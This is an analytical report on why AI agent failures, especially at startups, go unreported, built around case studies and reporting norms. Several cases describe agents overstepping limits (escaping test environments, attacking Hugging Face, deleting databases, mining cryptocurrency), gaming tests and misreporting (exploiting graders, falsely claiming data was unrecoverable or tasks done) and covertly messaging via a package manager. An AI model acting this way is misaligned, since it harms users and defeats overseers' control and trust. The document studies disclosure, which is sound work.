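Suppose large developers' agents cause 20 incidents in a year and the press covers half of them, while startups' agents cause 1,000 and the press covers 1%. A database built from news articles would contain ten incidents from each group. A reader might conclude that the two groups cause equal numbers of incidents, when startups cause 50 times as many. If journalists then became twice as interested in startups, the number of startup incidents in the database would double even if the actual number stayed the same. These figures are invented, and measuring the real effect would require sorting the database's entries by developer size and by who first revealed each failure.

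McGregor, the database's founder, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies and governments were also supposed to collect and share incidents, so that the database would rely less on outsiders. After eight years, this had not happened as intended. McGregor mainly blames legal liability, since people who sue a company can demand to see what it wrote about the harm, and points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

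McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about security flaws and would face less political resistance. McGregor also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, which would define kinds of incident and start with voluntary reporting.

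This advice suits large companies better than the 12-person startup, which has no in-house lawyer. Each company would also keep its lessons to itself, so other startups using the same model would not hear of them. A government that collected only security incidents would probably miss the deleted database, since nobody attacked the system. McGregor sees security as a first step towards wider reporting, but does not say how long the rest should take.

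A startup may have more records of its agent's failures than it realises. McGregor notes that companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports but have less alarming names. The startup's bug list could well be the best record of those failures.

### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that official records leave out. A burglary enters police statistics only if someone notices and reports it and an officer records it. The number of recorded burglaries can therefore rise because more victims come forward. To estimate what is missing, criminologists survey samples of households about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported.

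*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It covers 18 incidents made public between February and September 2026, grouped into 16 entries. It excludes cases known only from press coverage and requires a first-hand source, such as a statement from the developer or a victim. The developer's own account is a source for 12 of the 16 entries, and the only source for most of those 12. None of the developers in the 16 entries is a startup.

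Their method is nearly the opposite of the AI Incident Database's, but it misses similar cases. If an unknown startup and its customer both stay silent, there is no news article or first-hand account.

Even developers that look for failures miss some of them. Lemieux and Abouzeid give several examples from large companies:

- **OpenAI:** its monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it reported.
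- **Anthropic:** its first search of its records missed one of the four incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests.
- **Hugging Face:** after the July breach, its first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen or exposed secrets that a later analysis recovered.

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, used public data to trace suspicious activity by agents back to March 2026. The earliest case previously known was from May. OpenAI later said that reviewing its logs would take months and that it was notifying dozens of third parties.

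Partial monitoring is much better at finding repeated failures than rare ones. If a startup reads the logs from a random 20% of its agent's runs and recognises every failure it sees, it has an 80% chance of missing a single blocked attempt to delete a database. If the same failure happens in ten runs, the chance of missing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

It is unclear whether small developers miss a larger share of failures than these companies did. A startup has fewer people and tools for monitoring, but it also has far fewer runs to check, and its customers will usually complain if they lose data. Any gap is likely to be widest for near misses, because they cause no harm for customers to report.

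The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, avoided part of this problem by reporting how many runs its count came from. Its testers found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the testers had turned off some safeguards, so the result does not estimate how often agents fail in normal use, let alone how often a startup's agent does.

### Reading a blank entry

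In a survey of public documents, any startup that has published nothing about failures would get the entry "None found". One such startup may have read all its logs and found no failures. Another may keep no logs, and so not know that its agent has tried to delete customers' data. A third may know about a deletion and have persuaded the customer to keep quiet, while a fourth may have told every affected customer.

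To tell them apart, someone would need to see the startups' logs or ask their customers. Transluce's method would be little help because it depends on traces that agents leave in public, and a business agent often works entirely inside its customer's systems.

A long list of failures is just as hard to interpret. A startup that reads every log and publishes 12 near misses will look worse than a competitor that keeps no logs, even if the startup's agent is safer. In the index, Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those fields describes a known incident. A buyer who avoided every agent with a known incident would reject Claude Code but could still choose Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer, which has seven of the eight fields blank.

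## Startups that disclosed, and startups that were exposed

Counts of public documents cannot show why a developer stayed silent, so this section looks at who spoke first in seven episodes from 2024 to 2026, how developers replied when outsiders spoke first, and what happened to the companies afterwards. The developer spoke first in only one episode, when Sakana AI described harmless misbehaviour by a research system it was launching. In the other six, a victim, a customer or a member of the public spoke first. None of the startups suffered a lasting loss that outsiders can measure. All seven episodes are known because somebody chose to publicise them, so they cannot show how often small developers disclose.

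### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in environments without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package manager that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents got from these environments to another company's servers.

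During training in May and June, agents discovered that they could leave files in Artifactory for other agents to read, and began using it as a message board. They also found ways to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again. Agents that were stuck on their tasks then went looking for solutions online:

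- **9 July:** an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and later attacks started from there.
- **10 July:** an agent found Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet.
- **11 July:** agents used previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets to run their own commands on its servers.
- **12 July:** they had administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

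The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most already had the correct answer, and OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had found it. These agents had read the evaluation's public code and concluded that the grader would check this.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and published an account on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the intruder got in and said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face admitted that it did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data, or which model powered the agents. By then it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, started replacing its credentials and told the police. The attack had spread over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on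 any day.

For several days, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 records of what the agents did on its systems, but nothing that identified their owner. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and its own logs, but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk by OpenAI staff. On 16 July, still unaware of its own role, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack.

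OpenAI published this the next day, although it may have had no legal duty to do so. It made the connection nine days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, which is less than the "several weeks" in Wheatley's account. But in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know this. A warning is more likely to reach the leaders of a 12-person startup, though the startup may have nobody watching for warning signs.

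OpenAI later isolated the model that had led the attack, tightened its closed environments and increased its monitoring. It also used 3 million hours of chip time to search more than 7 billion logs. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) values that computing at $4 million to $15 million. A small developer could not afford such a search, but it would also have fewer logs to search.

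Hugging Face took a risk by publishing first, because it told customers about weaknesses in its own systems while it still could not say whether their data was safe. But it was the victim of an unusually capable attacker, which made the story easier to tell than one about its own product destroying a customer's data. It also had a commercial reason to publish, since its business depends on open models. Commercial models had refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines and said so in the disclosure.

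Hugging Face gained some influence over OpenAI once OpenAI had come forward. OpenAI gave Hugging Face's defenders access to its restricted cybersecurity models and investigated the breach with them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked for $100 million worth of computing to build defences and for the release of the details of the attack. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face did not sue. The company joined the alliance that soon proposed the SAFE exchange.

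Modal, a startup that also had not built the agents, had less control over how its part became public. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's technical account in late July mentioned an environment on a third party's infrastructure, and that Reuters then identified the third party as Modal. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) and said the weakness was in a customer's application. In its own note, Modal said that anyone on the internet could run code in that application without logging in, and that Modal's platform had remained secure. Hugging Face then amended its post to say the same, according to Fortune (2026).

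The correction came quickly, but the press had already connected Modal with a famous hack. A startup that publishes a failure can cause the same problem for its cloud host or model provider, so it should check the facts with them before naming them.

### PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway, using a key it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that it also gave full control over the company's account.

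Crane, who runs PocketOS, alerted Railway's executives on the social network X within ten minutes. He published his full account there the next day, Saturday 25 April. He could hardly have hidden the failure from his customers, because people were arriving at car rental offices that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

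Publicity was also a way for Crane to pressure Railway, which after 30 hours still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. His post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. The attention probably helped, and the owner of an unknown business with few followers might have waited longer.

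Railway published its own account on the Tuesday, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab acknowledged there that deletions through the company's programming interface took effect at once, whereas customers who used the website had 48 hours to undo them. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. It also conceded that its process for creating keys made it too easy to choose one with more access than the job needed, and promised to revisit that process.

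Four companies held evidence about the deletion, and only two of them published any:

| Company | Evidence it held or probably held | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (deployer) | Its instructions to the agent, the file with the key, the agent's output, the effect on its customers | A long account with extracts |
| Railway (cloud provider) | Its record of the request, the key's permissions, off-site backups | An account of the deletion and the repair |
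| Cursor (agent builder) | The system prompt, the scaffolding code, logs of the agent's steps | No statement in the first days |
| Anthropic (model provider) | The exact model version, training details, perhaps the prompts and outputs | No statement in the first days |

Railway's evidence showed that it kept separate backups for disasters, correcting Crane's claim that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Tom's Hardware still had no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the recovery. This matters because Cursor, and perhaps Anthropic, could best show why the agent chose to delete anything.

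Crane relied instead on the agent's own explanation, which listed the safety rules the agent had broken. This is weak evidence, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards from the record of the conversation, and the explanation can be plausible without matching what caused the error.

Speaking out also brought Crane some blame. He shared his account on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the username jeremyccrane in a thread titled *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. A leading comment there called anyone who demands a confession from an agent too immature to use one. After reading Crane's post, sungkhum started a thread on Railway's forum titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, where another user remarked that people would be fine if they did not leave a powerful key "in a random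 file like this guy did". Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned key.

Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit has become public. Neither PocketOS nor Cursor has published figures on customers lost. Crane told ABC News he still uses AI every day.

Another deployer told a very similar story but blamed himself. In early 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete, and it destroyed the database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff and then published an account, apparently without outside pressure. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had let it carry out changes from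 start to finish.

Both men told the public more than the builders of their agents did, but a deployer's account mostly covers what the deployer could see. Grigorev's readers learned to supervise agents more closely, and Crane's learned to limit keys and keep backups elsewhere, but neither group learned how often the same agent had done this to other people.

### Replit

Replit's case is closer to that of the 12-person startup whose database was deleted, because Replit built the agent that failed. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and posting his progress on social media. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to freeze all changes, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered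 it, according to Vanlightly.

The agent's false statement about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. The false statement also shows why a startup needs its own logs, since a startup that relied on the agent's explanation would have reported the loss as permanent.

Lemkin made the failure public while it was still unfolding. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X about two days later. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit soon separated customers' development databases from their live ones, and added a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan without changing anything.

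Replit's quick reply is some evidence that a startup can respond candidly when a customer exposes it, but it is little evidence of what Replit would have done if Lemkin had complained privately. Lemkin had a large following and was already writing about the product every day, so Replit could not have kept the incident quiet. Replit might have given a customer with no audience the same refund and repair without anyone else learning what had happened.

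Replit does not seem to have suffered financially. In September 2025, less than two months after the deletion, it raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. Replit falls below the thresholds of the frontier AI laws, but it already had annualised revenue of more than $100 million and could withstand such an incident far more easily than a startup with 40 customers.

### Sakana AI

Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, disclosed one agent failure itself, and outsiders exposed another six months later. In August 2024 it launched the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine learning experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and drafts a paper on the results. In one run, the system changed its code so that the program kept starting new copies of itself. In another, an experiment exceeded its time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

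Sakana AI described both runs in a light-hearted passage on bloopers in its launch announcement. The accompanying paper recommended running the system in a closed environment. How long the company had known about the runs is not public. The failures affected only its own computers, so no customer could have complained. The month after the launch, the company announced that it had raised more than $100 million.

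The second failure undermined Sakana AI's claim about its product. On 20 February 2025 the company introduced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites low-level code for graphics chips, and reported that the new code could run 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Within about a day, outside users who ran some of the code found that one program was about three times slower.

The agent had exploited a flaw in the test. The test checked each program by comparing its output with the correct answer, which was still in the computer's memory from an earlier step. Some of the agent's programs could pick up that answer without doing the calculation, so they appeared correct and extremely fast.

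Sakana AI then added an explanation to its announcement. The company credited the outside users, said the agent had also found other ways to exploit the benchmark, apologised and promised a revised paper. It made its tests harder to cheat, and in September 2025 its researchers published a more robust benchmark for the same task. In November the company raised about $135 million at a valuation of roughly $2.65 billion.

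The difference between the two cases probably has little to do with Sakana AI's honesty. Its staff apparently did not know about the flaw in February, and outsiders could find it so quickly only because the company had published the code. If a startup had announced the same speeds but kept its code private, both it and its customers might have gone on believing them.

The two failures also affected the company's image differently. An agent that rewrites its own time limit seems resourceful, so the story helped advertise the system. Some suspected that OpenAI benefited in a similar way from the Hugging Face breach. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that OpenAI needed to raise money and that investors take stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful. A 12-person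 startup would get no such benefit from telling buyers that its coding agent mistook their records for a test copy.

### Cursor's invented policy

The clearest delay in disclosure by a large developer in 2026 was OpenAI's silence about the German wiki. There seems to be no equally well-documented case from that year involving a small developer. An older example comes from Cursor in April 2025, when the company behind it was much smaller than at the time of the PocketOS deletion. The system that failed was an automated assistant that answered customers' support emails, which is simpler than a coding agent.

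A bug had been logging Cursor users out. When customers asked why, the company's AI support assistant blamed a new policy that did not exist. Users spread the news among software developers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions, according to Fortune. They also complained that Cursor had not been open about using AI to answer them. Michael Truell, one of the founders, eventually acknowledged the false answer on Reddit and apologised for the confusion. Fortune criticised the delay and got no reply to its questions. Cursor later began labelling support emails written by AI.

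The company delayed disclosure but did not deny the failure, and it may have needed the time to find out what had happened. Of the seven episodes, this is the only one in which customers publicly linked the failure to their decision to leave. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. In June 2025 the company announced that it had raised $900 million at a valuation of nearly $10 billion, which suggests that the cancellations did not worry its investors much.

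### Who spoke first

| Episode | Who made it public | How soon | What followed for the company that built the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's time limits, 2024 | The developer | At the system's launch | Raised more than $100 million |
| Sakana AI's false speeds, 2025 | Outside users | About a day after the launch | Apology and new tests; raised about $135 million |
| Cursor's support assistant, 2025 | Customers | Soon after receiving the false answers | Some reported cancellations; raised $900 million |
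| Replit, 2025 | A customer | While the failure was unfolding | Refund and new safeguards; raised $250 million |
| Grigorev's website, 2026 | The deployer | In a later account | No known loss |
| PocketOS, 2026 | The deployer | The next day | No known loss |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | The victim | Within days of detecting it | OpenAI spent computing worth $4 million to $15 million |

The developer disclosed the failure before anyone else did in one of the seven episodes. The proportion is one in four if we count only small developers, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor in its later, larger form. One more case would change either fraction a great deal.

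Who reports a failure first depends partly on who could see it. Lemkin, Crane and the users of Sakana AI's code noticed at once that something was wrong, and they had no reason to wait for the developer. But nobody outside Sakana AI had seen the AI Scientist extend its time limit, so only the company could have reported it. A developer that reports a failure after its customer does may therefore not have been trying to hide it.

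A developer's behaviour after exposure is better evidence of its candour. Replit and Sakana AI replied within days, accepted fault and changed their products. OpenAI identified its own models when Hugging Face could not, and named them publicly a day later. Cursor had made no statement about PocketOS by the time the data had been recovered. The two smaller companies compare well with the larger ones, but with so few cases this could easily be chance.

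Most entries in Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection draw on the developer's own account, which gives nearly the opposite impression. But the collection contains no startups, and its rules exclude failures known only from the press.

### Lost customers, money and lawsuits

These cases give little reason to fear that one published failure will ruin a startup. No lawsuit against the developers over these failures seems to have become public, and Replit, Sakana AI and Cursor each raised a large sum within a year of its own failure.

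Hugging Face did even better. Nusca (2026) reports in *It's official* that Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion on 3 September, seven weeks after the disclosure. That is nearly three times its last valuation, which was $4.5 billion in 2023 according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face explores a sale at a $13bn valuation*. But Nvidia had already tried to invest $500 million the year before the deal, and Nusca attributes the purchase to Nvidia's interest in open-weight models, without mentioning the breach. The disclosure evidently did not prevent the sale, and its effect on the price is unknown.

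The funding rounds are equally hard to interpret. Investors were paying more and more for AI companies throughout this period, so Replit might have received a higher valuation without the deletion. A fair test would compare Replit with similar startups that had no public failure, but nobody has published one.

Some losses would also go unrecorded. If a buyer read about a deleted database and chose a competitor, no news story would mention it, and the startup might never find out. A small developer could lose three of its ten customers this way and close a few months later without anyone connecting the closure to the failure.

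Scrutiny is a more visible drawback of disclosure. Arnold and Llerena expect that, while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will be examined more closely than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience fits this. It was praised for its openness about the Hugging Face breach, but it also faced the European Commission's investigation and questions from reporters about what else its agents had entered. Crane's experience also fits, on a smaller scale, since critics could use the details he published about his own key to blame him.

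### The failures nobody publicised

Those who exposed these failures could reach unusually large audiences. Lemkin already had a large following, Crane had millions of readers by the end of the weekend, and most AI developers use Hugging Face. The failures were also easy to notice, because a database vanished or a program ran slowly. Journalists then spread the news further. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS, for instance, collects several press articles that all trace back to Crane's post.

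Such a sample can mislead even about how often developers are the first to disclose a failure. Suppose small developers' agents fail 1,000 times in a year, developers are first to publish ten of those failures, and customers expose another 40. The public knows of 50 cases, and developers disclosed 20% of them first. If new contracts forbid most customers to talk, and customers expose only five failures, the public knows of 15 cases, and developers disclosed 67% of them first. Developers would look more than three times as candid, although they had published the same ten failures.

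Because of the same problem, a founder cannot tell from the known consequences whether disclosing a failure is better for a startup than hiding it. That would require comparing startups that published a failure with startups that successfully hid one, and the second group is unknown by definition. Startups that were exposed are not a substitute, because they either could not keep the failure hidden or never had a chance to try.

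Some participants in the Hugging Face breach remain anonymous, even though three companies have described it in detail. OpenAI said its models had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it would notify the owners directly. Neither OpenAI nor Modal named the customer whose open application became the base for the attack. That customer may well be a small developer, since it was testing AI agents' hacking skills, and it has apparently never commented publicly.

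## Why research groups publish some failures and not others

How much a research group publishes about an agent failure seems to depend more on whether the group was looking for it than on how serious it was. A failure the group set out to find can become its own paper, while one that turns up during other work may get a paragraph or no mention.

### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, introduces ROME, an open-source coding agent, and the software the team built to train it. The abstract covers the training method and benchmark scores. On page 15, in a passage on how it assembled its safety training data, the team also reports that an agent had broken out of its test environment.

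Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and others like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring in later runs, so they compared the alert times with their records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was calling tools and running code.

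In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network to a computer outside it, which can let someone back in past the firewall. The team also found that an agent had mined cryptocurrency on chips reserved for training. No prompt included instructions to do either. The mining took computing time from the team, so it was an incident and not just a near miss.

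The team released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January, but few people noticed the passage until March, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI research firm Pluralis, posted it on X. He called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Axios followed with a news story on 7 March, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

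The OECD's incident monitor has an entry with the same date, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). It apparently draws on the news story rather than the paper, because its explanation of why the case counts begins with a chatbot wrongful-death lawsuit that Axios mentioned in passing. The failure entered the monitor only after a journalist reported it, more than two months after the developers had published it themselves.

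The team probably reported the failure because it justified part of their method. It was their reason for building a new training dataset, which contains scenarios that tempt an agent to do something unsafe, such as changing protected system files to finish a coding task, and examples of an agent behaving safely. If the researchers had only tightened the firewall, the failure would have had no obvious place in a paper about training.

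The passage also leaves out most of what another developer would want to know. The researchers write that they analysed their logs statistically, but they list three categories of problem without giving counts. They do not say how many runs they checked, how many went wrong or how long the mining lasted.

Readers commenting on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, have tried to fill the gaps. One pointed out that the passage comes in the paper's section on preparing data. The model that misbehaved may therefore have been one that produced training examples for ROME, not ROME itself.

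Another commenter quoted a much milder account from X and attributed it to Alibaba. In that account, someone had asked a model to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and the model simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated environment. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes a real connection to an outside address. The paper is better evidence than a second-hand quotation, but it has only a few paragraphs on the incident and no logs, so it doesn't settle which account is correct.

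Alibaba is a large developer, so its case only partly applies to small ones. A university group faces the same choice about what to put in a paper, but it may be less likely to detect unsafe behaviour in the first place. In Alibaba's case, the first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall, not from anything the researchers had built to monitor the agent. A group running agents on its own machines might have noticed only that training had slowed.

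### Trying to break agents on purpose

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to find failures in AI agents. The researchers, many of them at Northeastern University, set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each agent had its own rented virtual machine, an email account, access to a group chat and unrestricted use of the command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

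The researchers describe eleven cases in which they succeeded. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but gave out the number and bank details when the same person asked for the text of the email that contained them. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

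In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After some back and forth, it offered to reset its whole email account, and the researcher agreed. The reset removed the agent's access to its email, which its owner then had to set up again by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

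The next day, the owner asked the agent to post a summary of what had happened. It did so on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The researchers heard about this from acquaintances outside the laboratory. They had not planned any of it, and it would have been an odd digression in a paper about benchmark scores, but their paper was about failures, so they included it in the main text with pictures of both posts.

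Shapira and colleagues also had less to lose than the ROME team. They configured the agents, but other people built OpenClaw and trained the models, so the failures did not make the researchers' own work look bad. They put the full logs of the group chat online, far more than most companies have released about a failure.

### Results that stay in the drawer

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on agents mention behaviour their authors did not expect. The closest audit is *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 84 papers on agent evaluation published between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 83% used technical measures, such as how often the agent completed its task, and 53% used at least one measure of safety or governance.

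The second figure is probably generous, since the category includes explainability and compliance with rules as well as unsafe actions. The numbers are also rough. The researchers give technical shares of 96% for academic papers and 87% for industry papers, which cannot average 83% unless many papers belonged to neither group. Even a paper that measures safety may report only the results of its planned tests.

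Research on negative results, where a method did not work as hoped, gives some idea of how many go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse than the standard methods.

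A cleaner test comes from psychology, where some journals accept Registered Reports, papers they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of these, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of this very large gap may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they already doubt.

An accident with an agent is even harder to publish than a negative result, because a negative result at least answers the study's question. If an agent mines cryptocurrency during training, readers learn nothing from that about whether the training method works. Registered Reports would not help much either, because researchers cannot register an accident in advance.

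*Reproducibility* (2025) lists several reasons why negative results in AI go unpublished: reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, few people cite them, and some funders prefer good news. All of these apply to accidents too. A doctoral student who spends three weeks working out why an agent deleted a shared folder loses that time for their thesis and may end up with only an anecdote.

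### What conferences ask for

Most AI researchers publish at conferences, which could require them to report unexpected behaviour. Since late 2022, ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, have required every paper to include a section on its limitations. Their experience suggests that researchers would comply, but not necessarily in a useful way. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) used language models to classify the contents of 16,067 such sections from 2020 to 2025.

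Before conferences required a limitations section, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share rose to 97.8% at the first conference with the rule and reached 100% by EMNLP 2025. But the typical section is only about 140 words long, and it now covers more kinds of limitation than it used to. By 2025, over 65% of papers listed limited scope, such as testing only small models. Nearly all research has limited scope, so admitting it embarrasses nobody.

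Authors also soften the limitations they admit. When they followed a limitation with a different kind of statement, they turned to future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the order had been random. The limitations sections of 90 papers from 2025 stated no limitations, and a manual check found sections that mentioned one only as an idea for later research. Thaeprasit and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether authors do this deliberately.

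Papers written entirely by staff of large companies did not differ much from the rest. They admitted a limited scope somewhat less often (57% compared with 64%), and the other differences the researchers highlight could easily be due to chance. These sections therefore give little evidence that authors outside large companies are more candid, though most of those authors work at universities and few of the papers are about agents.

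A limitations section covers weaknesses in a paper's claims, and unsafe behaviour by an agent may not be one of them. An agent's escape during training does not make its benchmark score less accurate, so the ROME team could have written an honest limitations section without mentioning the firewall.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, comes a little closer with a checklist that asks authors to discuss the potential risks of their work, but authors can mark the question as not applicable. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* for SafeAgent, a system meant to make agents safer. A paper about a tool that simulates dangerous situations for agents seems like a natural place to discuss what could go wrong, though they may have reasoned that a safety tool reduces risk. One example doesn't show how often authors mark the question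 this way.

The rules of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, are broader but no more direct. Its *Main Track Handbook* tells authors to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research and to consider whether it could cause serious accidents in use. It does not require a separate section on wider impacts. The section of its ethics code on harm caused by the research process covers human participants and datasets, but not agents that act outside their test environment.

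NeurIPS invites papers on negative results, but a report of an accident would rarely qualify. The conference's 2026 reviewing guidelines require more than an observation that an experiment did not turn out as expected. Authors must explain the result through deeper analysis and show that it both changes how people think about an important question and contradicts a popular belief. An agent that starts mining cryptocurrency might contradict a popular belief, but a few paragraphs on how the team discovered it would not provide the required analysis.

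The required analysis can be expensive for a small group, especially if the failure is rare. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, the group would need about 10,000 runs to see it ten times, which is hardly enough to study the cause. At an assumed $0.50 per run, those runs would cost $5,000. Testing a possible explanation would take another 10,000 runs with the suspected cause removed. For a failure that happens once in ten runs, each set would need only 100 runs and cost $50. High standards of proof therefore make common failures much easier to publish than rare ones, even though a rare failure can do more damage.

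Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out failures. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages, but appendices don't count towards the limit, so any author could add a page on what the agents did unexpectedly. The conference could make this routine by asking for it in its checklist, along with the number of runs. Authors might answer as briefly as they do in limitations sections, but even "none noticed in 4,000 runs, logs not read" would be more informative than no report.

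### Accounts, ethics rules and sponsors

Even a group that wants to publish may worry about its model provider. Providers' usage policies generally forbid users from eliciting various harmful outputs, and a provider can close violators' accounts or take legal action. A researcher who red-teams an agent (attacks it to find its weaknesses) may have to do what the policy forbids, for example when testing whether the agent will help with a break-in. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) describes researchers who fear losing their accounts or facing legal reprisals for doing such research or releasing the findings.

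For a small group, losing its account with a model provider can be worse than receiving a lawyer's letter. If all its projects run on that provider's model, a suspension over one experiment stops the others too. A group could also fear suspension after an accident, since the provider would learn from the publication that the group's account was the source of, say, an attempt to enter someone else's network. Groups can avoid this risk by running open-weight models on their own machines, but then they learn less about the commercial models that most agents run on.

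Ethics rules can make researchers more careful about planned tests but less willing to report accidents. Universities require prior review of many studies that involve people, so researchers planning a deliberate test have a reason to consider who might get hurt. An accident happens without that preparation, and if an agent emails strangers or exposes their data, describing it in a paper may reveal that the group should have asked for approval and didn't. NeurIPS can reject a paper for breaking its ethics code, withdraw one it has already published, and inform the authors' universities. These penalties are meant to prevent careless research, but an author who leaves the accident out is much less likely to face them.

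A research group may also hesitate to publish a failure of a company's model if that company gives it free model access or research money, even if no contract forbids publication. Nobody knows how often this happens, because there is no record of unwritten papers.

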